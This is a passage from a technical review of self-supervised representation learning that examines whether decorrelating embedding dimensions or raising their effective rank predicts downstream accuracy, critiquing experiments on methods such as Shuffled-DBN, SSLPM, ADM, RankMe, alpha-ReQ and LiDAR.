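A linear probe trained without a weight penalty can undo any invertible linear transformation of the embedding, including whitening, but it can't recover a direction that has vanished. When lower correlation goes with higher accuracy, the cause must be something else that changed with the correlation, such as the embedding gaining information or spreading more evenly over its directions.

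### Adding and removing a decorrelation term

Hua and colleagues obtained large gains in 2021 by whitening the projector's output. Exact whitening of many outputs needs a very large batch, so their layer, decorrelated batch normalisation (DBN), splits the outputs into groups and whitens each group separately. This leaves correlations between groups, which a variant called Shuffled-DBN addresses by assigning the outputs to new random groups for every batch, so that any two outputs are sometimes whitened together.

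With 512 outputs in groups of 64, shuffling lowered the mean absolute correlation, raised the rank of the outputs and improved accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table gives linear probe accuracy after 200 epochs on each dataset.

| Dataset | SimCLR | Barlow Twins | DBN | Shuffled-DBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.96% | 89.02% | 86.32% | 89.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.86% | 62.84% | 56.49% | 62.95% |
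| STL-10 | 85.50% | 85.43% | 82.36% | 86.02% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 42.65% | 45.33% | 40.37% | 45.96% |

Shuffling added 3.2 to 6.5 points to DBN's scores. Encoders trained on Tiny ImageNet also transferred better to CIFAR-100 with shuffling, scoring 57.17% compared with 52.95% without it. But plain DBN, which whitens only partially, scored below SimCLR, an ordinary contrastive method, on three of the four datasets.

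Larger groups remove more correlation. Linear probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.52% with groups of 16 to 88.75% with groups of 64, then fell to 88.29% with groups of 128. Nearest-neighbour accuracy rose throughout, from 83.41% to 87.59%. On the full ImageNet, Shuffled-DBN reached 65.18%, compared with the 61.9% that Hua and colleagues list for SimCLR and the 67.5% they list for MoCo v2, both contrastive methods.

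The correlations in the embedding may have changed less than those in the projector's output. Manna and colleagues found that the decorrelating effect of InfoNCE does not fully reach a network's earlier layers. But a decorrelating loss can affect the encoder too. *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning* (2026) combined a loss that contrasts dimensions with one that contrasts inputs, and found less redundancy in the encoder's own output on 10,000 held-out images.

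### Replacing the correlation penalty with a game

In 2024, Zollikofer and colleagues asked whether removing more than pairwise correlation would help further. Their method, self-supervised learning with predictability minimization (SSLPM), keeps the invariance term of Barlow Twins and replaces the correlation penalty with a prediction game.

1. The encoder and projector process a batch of pictures, and the method standardises each output dimension.
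2. A random mask hides about half of the values.
3. A second model, the predictor, learns to fill in the hidden values from the visible ones.
4. The encoder trains to make the predictor fail, while still matching the two copies of each picture.

The encoder's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 - \lambda \cdot (\text{predictor's mean squared error})$$

where $C_{ii}$ is the correlation of dimension $i$ between the two copies, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the game. Every dimension has variance 1, so an error near 1 means that the predictor does no better than guessing zero each time.

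One version uses ridge regression as the predictor, which detects only linear redundancy. Another uses a neural network trained by gradient descent, which can also detect non-linear redundancy if it has more than one layer. Zollikofer and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders and measured their linear probe accuracy.

| Redundancy term | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\lambda = 0$) | 77.7% | 34.1% | 50.8% |
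| Barlow Twins correlation penalty | 92.2% | 70.9% | 80.3% |
| Game with ridge regression | 92.7% | 70.5% | 79.2% |
| Game with a one-layer network | 90.4% | 67.7% | 76.2% |
| Game with a three-layer network | 86.7% | 47.7% | 64.3% |

Removing the redundancy term reduced performance by 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by more on the other datasets. But the invariance term alone allows dimensional collapse, so the comparison is between a loss that prevents collapse and one that doesn't. It does not show that an encoder with a mean absolute correlation of 0.05 would outperform one with 0.10.

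On every measure that Zollikofer and colleagues used, the one-layer network left less redundancy than ridge regression and the other network predictors. Its encoder was still 2.3 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the one from ridge regression.

The results for deeper networks are harder to interpret. Once the predictor had two or more layers, accuracy dropped steeply, but the game also removed much less redundancy. Because the training didn't work as designed, the low scores don't show whether successfully removing non-linear redundancy would help. Zollikofer and colleagues also tuned this version only on CIFAR-10 and reused the settings elsewhere, which may explain part of the larger drops on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. They rightly conclude only that they found no evidence that removing more complex redundancy improves performance.

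### When a classifier ignores colour

A decorrelation term helped much more in an experiment by De Plaen and colleagues, who trained an ordinary classifier with labels. They used Clevr-4, a set of 100,000 synthetic images whose objects vary independently in shape, texture, colour and number, with ten options for each. The training labels gave only the shape, so a classifier could succeed while discarding everything else.

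Their method, adversarial dependence minimization (ADM), is another prediction game. One set of small networks transforms each dimension to expose any dependence, and another set predicts the result from the remaining dimensions. De Plaen and colleagues measured the remaining dependence with the squared distance correlation, which is zero only if a dimension is independent of all the others. They then tested a nearest-neighbour classifier on all four properties.

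| Training | Shape | Texture | Colour | Number | Squared distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 100.0% | 25.0% | 16.4% | 36.1% | 0.409 |
| Labels and ADM | 99.9% | 81.8% | 98.9% | 36.0% | 0.038 |

When trained on the labels alone, the encoder had no reason to record colour, and accuracy on colour was close to the 10% expected by chance. When the loss also rewarded independent dimensions, the encoder needed other information to fill them, and it used colour and texture. Accuracy on the number of objects didn't improve, although that number was just as independent of shape, so the method doesn't control which information an encoder learns.

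### Equal correlation, unequal accuracy

Encoders trained with different decorrelation terms can have almost the same correlation between dimensions but very different accuracies. *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning* (2026) compared four objectives for a model that learns new classes over a series of tasks, with only a few examples of each class. The scores are from one of the tests in CGQA, an image benchmark.

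| Objective | Mean absolute correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-correlation penalty | 0.042 | 93.46% |
| Spectral penalty | 0.044 | 88.68% |
| VICReg | 0.049 | 87.33% |
| No decorrelation | 0.197 | 88.15% |

The cross-correlation penalty gave the lowest correlation and the highest accuracy. The spectral penalty came within 0.002 of that correlation but scored 4.8 points lower, which the paper attributes to whitening the embeddings too strictly. The paper concludes that some decorrelation is necessary. The other results give this little support, because the encoder with no decorrelation beat VICReg despite a correlation four times as high. The correlations also come from a single training run.

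### Sentence encoders

For text, the form of the decorrelation term also matters. Adding a Barlow Twins term to SimCSE lowered its average similarity score, while adding the dimension-wise contrastive loss of Xu and colleagues raised it.

The gain appeared on six of the seven test sets and was largest on the STS Benchmark, where the score rose from 76.85 to 79.39. The score hardly changed on the seventh, SICK-R. The full method, SimCSE++, raised the average by 1.80 points, but it also switches off dropout when encoding negatives. That change alone raised the average by 0.88 points, so decorrelation accounts for only part of the improvement.

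Weighting the dimension-wise loss too heavily also hurts text encoders. Raising its weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered the development set score from 83.77 to 77.79.

The loss had a much larger effect on plain BERT, which had no contrastive fine-tuning. Training with the dimension-wise loss on Wikipedia sentences raised the average from 56.70 to 67.07, while whitening fitted to the same kind of text raised it to 61.33. This fits the pattern in images, where decorrelation helps most when the starting point is poor. Training with the loss doesn't isolate the effect of correlation, though, because the loss also pulls the two versions of each sentence together, dimension by dimension.

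### Varying the strength of the redundancy term

Zollikofer and colleagues also trained Barlow Twins and SSLPM with different weights $\lambda$ on the redundancy term. At $\lambda = 0.01$, SSLPM did about as badly as with no redundancy term. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved as $\lambda$ increased, but fell sharply above 0.25. At $\lambda$ of 1 or 2, accuracy was below its best even though the predictor's error was close to 1, meaning that the projector's outputs were almost unpredictable from one another.

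The training curves suggest why. The invariance loss nearly vanished early in training, then rose again as the encoder learned to make its dimensions harder to predict, especially when $\lambda$ was large. An encoder trained mainly to make its dimensions unpredictable becomes worse at giving two copies of the same picture similar outputs.

When the embeddings themselves had less linear redundancy, accuracy was higher in both methods and on all three datasets. The p-values were below 0.01, meaning a link at least this strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if there were none. Accuracy peaked at intermediate levels of non-linear redundancy and of average absolute covariance (AAC, which equals the mean absolute correlation), and then declined.

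A larger $\lambda$ did not always leave less redundancy in the embedding, because the loss acts on the projector's output. The relation between redundancy and accuracy therefore doesn't show that increasing the penalty will help. It also doesn't separate the effect of redundancy from the effects of other things $\lambda$ changes, such as how well the encoder matches the two copies. Some of the encoders had trained badly, which could produce both high redundancy and low accuracy.

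Projector depth had a clearer effect. With more projector layers, the embedding's linear and non-linear redundancy fell, but the AAC showed no clear trend, so a researcher who tracked only pairwise correlations would have missed the change.

### Smaller photographs, less correlation, higher accuracy

Klüttermann and colleagues (2024) report the strongest correlation between mean absolute correlation and accuracy. They studied re-identification, the task of recognising an individual object in a new photograph by ranking earlier photographs by similarity. Their main dataset has 5,088 photographs of 636 galvanized metal plates, whose surface patterns differ from plate to plate.

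They trained small networks from scratch with the triplet loss. Each training example consists of a photograph $a$, another photograph $b$ of the same plate and a photograph $c$ of a different one. With $d$ as the distance between two embeddings, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ d(a,b) - d(a,c) + 1\big)$$

It is zero when the other plate is at least 1 farther away than the matching photograph. Unlike InfoNCE, it compares each photograph with only one negative at a time.

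Shrinking the photographs from 256 pixels across to 128 and then to 85 made recognition more accurate, although smaller photographs contain less information. Klüttermann and colleagues extended the series down to about 37 pixels and plotted each network's accuracy against the mean absolute correlation between its embedding dimensions. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.994 with this measure and −0.75 with $D - \text{rank}$, the number of dimensions minus the rank.

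One proposed explanation is that a network of limited size can learn either a few complex features or many simple ones. Larger photographs require more complex features, so the network learns fewer distinct ones and fills the remaining dimensions with near copies of those.

But changing the resolution also changed the network. After three rounds of convolution and pooling, it flattens the remaining grid into one long list of numbers, which feeds a fully connected layer of 128 units. A larger photograph leaves a larger grid and therefore needs more weights. Working through the layers gives these sizes:

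| Width of photograph | Numbers entering the first fully connected layer | Weights in the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| 256 pixels | 12,544 | 1,660,000 |
| 128 pixels | 2,304 | 353,000 |
| 85 pixels | 784 | 158,000 |
| 37 pixels | 16 | 60,000 |

These counts assume convolutions without padding, which reproduces the 8.3 million parameters that Klüttermann and colleagues give for five networks together.

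The network for the largest photographs has 28 times as many weights as the one for the smallest, but both learn from 10,000 triplets. The larger network could easily memorise details of the training plates that don't help with new ones. Each convolution also covers a larger part of the plate when the photograph is small. Either effect could change both accuracy and correlation without one causing the other. Averaging the grid down to a fixed size before the fully connected layer would remove the difference in network size.

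Other experiments in the same paper don't show a similar link because the mean absolute correlation hardly changed. Both correlation and accuracy stayed nearly constant when Klüttermann and colleagues varied the learning rate, the activation function or the number of output dimensions. Correlation also stayed nearly constant during training, when accuracy would normally rise.

### Combining several networks

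Klüttermann and colleagues then tried to reduce the correlation by splitting the embedding among separately trained networks and joining their outputs. With 100 dimensions in total, the best ensemble reached 84.7% accuracy on the metal plates and 56.6% on a second dataset, of chipwood blocks from pallets. This was better than their best result from shrinking the photographs.

They next gave every network 25 dimensions, so the embedding grew as they added networks. Accuracy reached 94.0% on the plates, with about 14 networks, and 82.3% on the blocks, with about 35. The rise from 84.7% to 94.0% therefore came with both a larger ensemble and an increase from 100 to about 350 dimensions.

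Joining the outputs of separate networks lowers the mean absolute correlation between dimensions almost automatically. With 14 networks of 25 dimensions each, only 4,200 of the 61,075 pairs of dimensions, or 7%, lie within the same network. If the outputs of different networks were uncorrelated, the mean would be at most 0.07, even if all 25 dimensions in each network were identical. The outputs of networks trained on the same photographs are correlated to some extent, but the mean can still fall without any single network learning a better embedding.

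Ensembles also improve accuracy in ways unrelated to correlation, because the errors of separately trained networks partly cancel. The ensembles were more accurate than the networks trained on small photographs, even though the ensembles' mean absolute correlation was not always as low, which is direct evidence against correlation as the explanation. Making a single network wider also lowered correlation and raised accuracy, but by less than an ensemble with fewer parameters did.

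### Comparing seven training methods

Zollikofer and colleagues measured the redundancy of ResNet-18 encoders trained with seven methods, a comparison that tests whether low correlation between dimensions is useful for choosing an encoder.

| Method | Explicit decorrelation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | Yes | 92.21% | 70.94% | 80.31% |
| VICReg | Yes | 91.71% | 68.23% | 79.56% |
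| VIbCReg | Yes | 90.51% | 66.22% | 78.14% |
| SimCLR | No | 91.23% | 66.63% | 77.38% |
| MoCo v3 | No | 90.40% | 66.94% | 74.72% |
| NNCLR | No | 91.70% | 68.61% | 79.22% |
| BYOL | No | 93.03% | 71.04% | 76.12% |

SimCLR, MoCo v3 and NNCLR are contrastive, and VIbCReg is a variant of VICReg. BYOL uses no negatives and trains an encoder to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, linear redundancy had no detectable relation to accuracy, with p-values of 0.79 and 0.93. On ImageNet-100, encoders with less redundancy were more accurate on all three measures, with p-values below 0.05 for linear and non-linear redundancy.

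Seven encoders are too few to answer this question, because a correlation among them must exceed about 0.75 in absolute value to reach a p-value of 0.05. If the true correlation were −0.5, a test on seven encoders would detect it only about one time in five. The methods also differ by just 2.6 points in CIFAR-10 accuracy, whereas removing the redundancy term from Barlow Twins changed accuracy by about 15 points. A relation that is visible over a 15-point range can be hard to see among encoders that all perform well.

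The negative relation on ImageNet-100 should also be interpreted cautiously. The two most accurate methods there, Barlow Twins and VICReg, both penalise covariance directly, so any other advantage of their design would look like a benefit of low redundancy. BYOL ranks first on both CIFAR datasets but second to last on ImageNet-100, and with only seven methods, a shift that large in one of them can change the result.

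### Do the best methods decorrelate without trying?

Zollikofer and colleagues also argue from the same data that good methods must reduce redundancy implicitly. They report that every method that outperformed SSLPM (they name BYOL, Barlow Twins, VICReg and NNCLR) had significantly less redundant embeddings, even though these methods "do not perform active redundancy reduction".

This claim is odd because Barlow Twins and VICReg have explicit terms for reducing redundancy, as the paper says elsewhere. Only BYOL and NNCLR could support it. NNCLR beat SSLPM only on ImageNet-100, by 0.05 points. SSLPM's accuracy there had a standard deviation of 0.31 across three runs. When Zollikofer and colleagues trained the probe after the encoder instead of alongside it, SSLPM scored 79.99% and NNCLR 79.58%. VICReg also fell behind SSLPM, leaving only Barlow Twins ahead.

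BYOL's lead was larger, at 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100, so it is the only good evidence here for implicit redundancy reduction. Implicit reduction is still plausible, because contrastive repulsion can also lower correlations when the loss has no term for them, but the comparison does little to establish it.

### More dependence and higher accuracy on ImageNet

De Plaen and colleagues compared their own method with published ones, using ResNet-50 encoders on the full ImageNet. The result was the opposite of the one on ImageNet-100.

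| Method | Linear probe | Squared distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 60.6% | 0.111 |
| ADM | 65.3% | 0.022 |
| Barlow Twins | 73.2% | 0.128 |
| VICReg | 73.2% | 0.130 |
| BYOL | 74.3% | 0.145 |
| DINO | 75.3% | 0.490 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.93, so encoders with more dependent dimensions tended to be more accurate. DINO, which trains an encoder to match the output of a slowly updated copy, has by far the most dependence and the highest accuracy. Accuracy also rises with dependence among MoCo, Barlow Twins, VICReg and BYOL, so the pattern isn't due to DINO alone.

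Like the previous table, this one doesn't isolate the effect of dependence, because the encoders come from different training recipes and different years. For example, MoCo's 60.6% came after 200 epochs of training, while De Plaen and colleagues trained their own encoder for 300. But the table does show that the encoder with the most independent dimensions isn't always the best. ADM reduced dependence to about a sixth of the level in Barlow Twins and scored 7.9 points lower.

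### Why independence can cost accuracy

De Plaen and colleagues suggest that their encoder keeps the information but stores it in a form that a linear probe can't use. For example, suppose dimensions $x$ and $y$ are independent, each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the task is to say whether they are equal. A linear probe on $x$ and $y$ can get at most three of the four combinations right. If the encoder adds a third dimension, $xy$, the probe can get all four right, because $xy$ is 1 exactly when $x$ and $y$ are equal.

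The third dimension is uncorrelated with $x$ and $y$ but completely redundant, since they determine it. A penalty on pairwise correlation or linear redundancy would leave it alone, whereas a penalty on non-linear redundancy would push the encoder to remove it. This is one possible reason why linear decorrelation helped in the experiments above while more thorough methods didn't.

*LeJEPA* (2025) proposes a training method that uses no negative pairs and pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has independent dimensions and equal variance in every direction. It proves that this distribution is the best one for linear and non-linear probes when the later task is unknown.

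The reason is easiest to see for a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. Suppose the label varies along one direction of the embedding, and the probe minimizes its mean squared error plus 0.1 times the squared length of its weights. If the embedding has variance $v$ along that direction, the probe's predictions recover a share $v/(v+0.1)$ of the label's variation. Two dimensions that each have variance 1 have the same total variance whether or not they correlate, but correlation changes how that variance is spread across directions.

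| Correlation between the two dimensions | Direction of the label | Variance along it | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 1 | 91% |
| 0.9 | The strong direction | 1.9 | 95% |
| 0.9 | The weak direction | 0.1 | 50% |

The uncorrelated embedding has the best worst case, at 91%, but the correlated embedding is better for a task that depends on its strong direction. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) objects that the theorem holds only for the worst case over all later tasks. It also found that LeJEPA's trained embeddings are not isotropic, and that the method's penalty can be small even when the distribution is far from an isotropic Gaussian.

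The experiments fit this distinction. The classifier had kept almost no information about colour in Clevr-4, and more independent dimensions helped a great deal on that task. ImageNet's classes depend largely on features that survive cropping and colour changes, which self-supervised training already strengthens. An encoder can do well on them while using its dimensions unevenly, and making the dimensions more independent may use capacity for details that the classes don't need.

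*AdaDim* (2025) similarly argues that the best encoders balance two properties of an embedding, using many directions and sharing little information with the projector's output, instead of pushing either to its limit. Earlier work treated an embedding as good if it had both. The paper's training method, which adjusts the balance, beat common self-supervised baselines by up to 3% in accuracy.

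## Does the rank of the embeddings predict performance more reliably?

Effective rank works well for choosing between settings of one training method, but poorly for choosing between encoders in general. In 2022 and 2023, researchers proposed four ways to predict an encoder's downstream accuracy mainly from its spectrum. Studies from 2026 found much weaker links between spectrum and accuracy. In one, adding a contrastive loss more than doubled an encoder's effective rank but cut its accuracy by 18 percentage points.

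### Why use the spectrum?

Correlations between dimensions depend on the choice of axes and don't reveal when a dimension has nearly stopped varying. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix have neither problem.

*RankMe* adds that a linear probe's outputs can't vary along more directions than the embeddings do. Suppose a task has 100 equally common classes, with labels written as one-hot vectors. The labels then vary equally along 99 directions. If the embeddings vary along only nine, a least-squares probe can explain at most 9/99, or about 9%, of the variance in the labels.

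This limit applies to squared error, not accuracy. Low rank makes classification harder, but a probe picks the class with the highest output, so it could separate 100 classes placed around a circle in only two dimensions.

### Choosing settings for one method

For RankMe, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues trained 110 models with five methods, including SimCLR, VICReg and DINO. They varied the learning rate, weight decay and loss settings such as temperature. They computed the effective rank of the projector's outputs for 25,600 ImageNet images, then measured linear probe accuracy on the encoder's embeddings.

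Their selection rule is to train an encoder at each value of a setting and keep the one with the highest effective rank. If several values tie, the rule takes the first. The table compares this rule with choosing by accuracy on labelled ImageNet images and with α-ReQ, which uses how fast the eigenvalues fall. It reports the ImageNet probe accuracy of the encoders chosen by each method.

| Setting varied | Chosen with labels | Chosen by RankMe | Chosen by α-ReQ |
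|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, covariance weight | 68.2% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| VICReg, learning rate | 68.6% | 68.2% | 59.5% |
| SimCLR, temperature | 68.5% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| SimCLR, learning rate | 68.5% | 68.0% | 68.1% |
| DINO, student temperature | 72.4% | 72.4% | 66.2% |

Across all nine settings tested, RankMe's choice was 0.4 points below the best on average. It also worked on a different training set, iNaturalist 2018, which has 8,142 classes of plants and animals. RankMe's choice of VICReg's covariance weight scored 36.9% there, against 37.0% for the best choice. The gap was larger for SimCLR's temperature, at 27.1% against 28.6%.

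Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues restrict RankMe to comparing runs of a single method, because collapse is only one factor in accuracy. They describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, the best VICReg encoder did not have the highest rank.

They also report a correlation above 0.99, but it is between effective rank measured on ImageNet and effective rank measured on other datasets, not between effective rank and accuracy.

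### How fast should the eigenvalues fall?

RankMe is highest when all directions have equal variance. In 2022, Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, in *α-ReQ*, argued for a spectrum that falls at a particular rate. They took the idea from recordings of the visual cortex of mice and macaques, where the variance along the $n$-th direction is roughly proportional to $1/n$. Their model of the spectrum is

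$$\lambda_n \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, so they estimate $\alpha$ by fitting a line to the spectrum. They expect the best encoders to have $\alpha$ close to 1. With 1,000 dimensions, exact power laws give these effective ranks:

| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 1,000 | 787 | 180 | 5 |

By this account, an encoder with an effective rank of 180 should outperform one with 787, whereas RankMe would predict the opposite. Agrawal and colleagues give two theoretical reasons, both for a linear probe trained by gradient descent. A large $\alpha$ leaves so little variance in the weakest directions that the probe takes very long to learn to use them, while a small $\alpha$ raises the paper's upper bound on the probe's error for new inputs.

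They tested this on nine networks pretrained on ImageNet, using object recognition on STL-10 and scene recognition on indoor photographs. For STL-10, they report a correlation of −0.922 between $\alpha$ and accuracy, both among layers with $\alpha$ above 1 and among layers with $\alpha$ below 1. If accuracy peaked at $\alpha = 1$, the correlation for layers below 1 would be positive, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022), an earlier preprint on the same measure, also reports a strong link between accuracy and how close $\alpha$ is to 1.

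Many of the data points in the STL-10 test come from intermediate layers of the same networks. Deeper layers are usually both more accurate and closer to $\alpha = 1$, so the correlation is weak evidence of which of two finished encoders is better. A more relevant experiment compared Barlow Twins encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Across a wide range of training settings, $\alpha$ tracked accuracy but the training loss did not.

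Later tests were less favourable. The RankMe experiments found no clear link between $\alpha$ and accuracy. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) tested seven measures on 260 vision models and found that the estimate of $\alpha$ depends on which part of the spectrum the line is fitted to. Among models with $\alpha$ below 1, those closer to 1 tended to have lower accuracy, which contradicts the theory. The correlation between $\alpha$ and accuracy for these models was −0.54 on CIFAR-100 and −0.35 on ImageNet.

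Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a good $\alpha$ can't guarantee good performance, and their reason applies to every measure based only on the spectrum. Shuffling the embeddings among the images would leave the spectrum unchanged, but a probe could no longer predict the labels.

### Combining collapse with the training loss

One remedy is to also measure how well the encoder solves its training task. Li, Efros and Pathak did this in *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) for SimSiam, which trains a network without negative pairs to predict one altered copy of a picture from the other. SimSiam works well with large networks but not with small ones. On ImageNet, its linear probe accuracy was 68.1% with ResNet-50 and 30.0% with ResNet-18.

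The loss alone doesn't reveal the problem, because collapsed embeddings are easier to predict. Li and colleagues therefore measured collapse in the encoder's embeddings. They sorted the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d$, computed the share of the total held by the largest $i$ of them, and averaged this share over all $i$:

$$\text{collapse} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_i}{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_d}$$

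With 512 dimensions, the result is about 0.50 if all the singular values are equal and 0.75 if half are equal and the rest are zero. It is 1 if only one is above zero.

They then fitted a linear formula for ImageNet probe accuracy to 22 ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 encoders. The encoders differed in how much of ImageNet they had trained on and in what order.

| Predictor | Share of variance in accuracy explained |
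|---|---|
| Training loss alone | 6% |
| Collapse alone | 21% |
| Both | 95% |

Loss and collapse work together as predictors because each can be misleading on its own. The ResNet-18 trained on 1% of ImageNet showed no collapse but had a high loss. The one trained on 5% had collapsed slightly, but its loss was much lower, and it had the best nearest-neighbour accuracy of the ResNet-18 encoders trained on different amounts of data.

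The 95% describes how well the formula fits the encoders it was fitted to, so it may overstate how well the formula would predict the accuracy of new ones. Fitting it also required 22 accuracies measured with labels. Choosing between two encoders takes no labels if one has both a lower loss and less collapse, but otherwise the choice depends on the formula's fitted weights.

Li and colleagues also showed that preventing collapse raised accuracy. They split ImageNet into 100 chunks, trained on them one after another for the first part of training, and then switched to ordinary training. With the same loss and number of training steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 48.3% for ResNet-18 and from 16.8% to 50.3% for ResNet-34. Accuracy did not improve for ResNet-50, which had not collapsed.

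### Leaving noise out of the count

In *LiDAR*, Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) propose a rank measure that takes the training task into account. They point out that adding random numbers to an embedding would raise its effective rank without adding useful information. A loss such as VICReg's, which rewards variance and low covariance, could encourage this.

LiDAR is based on linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding directions that separate classes. LiDAR treats each image as its own class and altered copies of that image as members of the class.

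1. Make several altered copies of each of many pictures, and encode them all.
2. Compute $\Sigma_b$, the covariance matrix of the pictures' average vectors, which measures how pictures differ from one another.
3. Compute $\Sigma_w$, the average covariance among copies of the same picture, and add a small constant to its diagonal.
4. Take the effective rank of $\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$.

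LiDAR weights each direction by how much different pictures vary along it relative to copies of the same picture. Suppose ten directions have variance 1 between pictures and 0.1 between copies, and ten more contain independent random noise with variance 1 for each copy. The covariance matrix of all the copies has an effective rank of about 20. LiDAR gives about 10, because the pictures' averages over their copies don't differ along the noisy directions.

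Thilak and colleagues compared LiDAR with RankMe on ImageNet. Besides VICReg, SimCLR and DINO, they tested I-JEPA and data2vec, which hide parts of a picture and train the encoder to predict the embeddings of those parts. The table gives each measure's Spearman correlation with linear probe accuracy. This correlation depends only on how the measure and the accuracy order the models.

| Models | RankMe | RankMe on altered copies | LiDAR |
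|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, 32 settings | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| data2vec | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| I-JEPA, one setting varied at a time | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| I-JEPA, all settings random | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

RankMe's correlation of 0.32 for VICReg is far weaker than the original RankMe results suggest. Part of the difference may arise because Thilak and colleagues measured RankMe on the encoder's embeddings, while it was designed for the projector's outputs. When they computed LiDAR on VICReg's projector outputs instead, its results became much worse, and in some cases it correlated negatively with accuracy.

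A metric that correlates strongly with performance across many models may still not select one of the best. In the random I-JEPA trials, RankMe on altered copies had the highest correlation, 0.98, but the model it selected reached 53.4%, compared with 69.0% for the best model. LiDAR selected models that reached 61.2% or 66.9%, depending on which of I-JEPA's two encoders supplied the vectors.

LiDAR depends on how each method alters its pictures, so Thilak and colleagues also warn against using it to compare methods. It can also count directions that are useless for the later task. If the background of a photograph looks the same in every altered copy, LiDAR counts the directions that record it, even if the task concerns only the object in front.

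### Higher rank and lower accuracy

Thayani (2026), in *Breaking the Geometric Bottleneck*, found a case where raising the rank did harm. The experiment used distillation, training a small student network to imitate a large teacher on CIFAR-10 images. The teacher was the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained contrastively on images and their captions, and the student was a convolutional network with about 2 million weights.

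Thayani's basic loss trained the student to give each picture an embedding pointing in the same direction as the teacher's. The teacher's embeddings had an effective rank of 88.7, but the students' stayed between 15.9 and 16.7 whether they had 0.5 million or 8 million weights. To raise the rank, Thayani added InfoNCE between altered copies of each picture. A third version added the supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together all pictures with the same label. The table gives averages over three training runs.

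| Loss | Effective rank | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.8 | 72.2% |
| Imitation and InfoNCE | 40.8 | 54.2% |
| Imitation and supervised contrastive | 8.0 | 71.7% |

InfoNCE treats two different photographs of dogs as negatives and pushes them apart, although the teacher had placed them close together. Thayani measured what share of the variance along each principal direction lies between classes. InfoNCE lowered this share from 27% to 9% on average over the 16 strongest directions and raised it only from 1.3% to 2.1% in the next 22. The embeddings therefore spread into directions that have little to do with the classes, while the directions that had separated the classes separated them less well.

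Rank can rise without improving performance, as a simplified example shows. The averages of ten classes differ along at most nine directions. Suppose an embedding has equal variance along nine such directions and none elsewhere, so its effective rank is 9. If training adds 31 equally strong directions that record the background, the effective rank rises to 40, but only 22.5% of the variance relates to the class. A nearest-neighbour classifier would then often match pictures by their backgrounds.

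A linear probe could learn to ignore the 31 new directions, especially with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so those directions alone probably don't explain the 18-point drop in Thayani's experiment. The damage to the original class directions is the more likely cause.

The supervised contrastive student reached nearly the same accuracy with an effective rank of 8.0, close to the nine directions that ten classes need. But it trained on the labels that the probe tested, so its score doesn't show how well such a narrow embedding would work for a different task.

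With 100 classes, low rank did more harm. Thayani repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 with a different teacher, DINOv2.

| Loss | Effective rank | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 54.5 | 40.7% |
| Imitation and InfoNCE | 88.1 | 37.0% |
| Imitation and supervised contrastive, temperature 0.05 | 16.2 | 24.0% |
| Imitation and supervised contrastive, temperature 1 | 31.8 | 33.9% |

Raising the temperature of the supervised loss raised rank and accuracy together. Thayani concludes that expansion helps when the loss uses class labels and hurts when it doesn't. The CIFAR-100 results support this only in part, because InfoNCE, which uses no labels, beat every version of the supervised loss. A simpler explanation fits both tables, which is that an encoder needs enough directions for the classes in the task and gains little from extra ones. All this evidence comes from one kind of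 small network trained by imitation, so ordinary contrastive training may behave differently.

### Comparing hundreds of encoders

Arputharaj and colleagues tested whether rank can help someone choose among published encoders. They computed every measure on the encoder's embeddings because publishers usually release models without the projector. RankMe's Spearman correlation with probe accuracy across all 260 models ranged from 0.09 to 0.46 over six datasets.

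The correlations were much stronger within a single family of networks, such as 0.84 for ResNets on CIFAR-100. But wider networks have more dimensions, so they can reach a higher rank, and they also tend to be more accurate. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the number of dimensions, the ResNet correlation fell to −0.42. For RegNets, another family of convolutional networks, the correlation on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, fell from 0.80 to −0.83. Much of RankMe's success within families therefore seems to reflect network width.

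Intrinsic dimension was the most consistent predictor in the study, and lower values went with higher accuracy. It is the number of directions along which the embeddings vary locally, estimated from each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. A curve winding through a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a rank of 3. Embeddings can also have high rank and low intrinsic dimension, so this result doesn't directly contradict RankMe.

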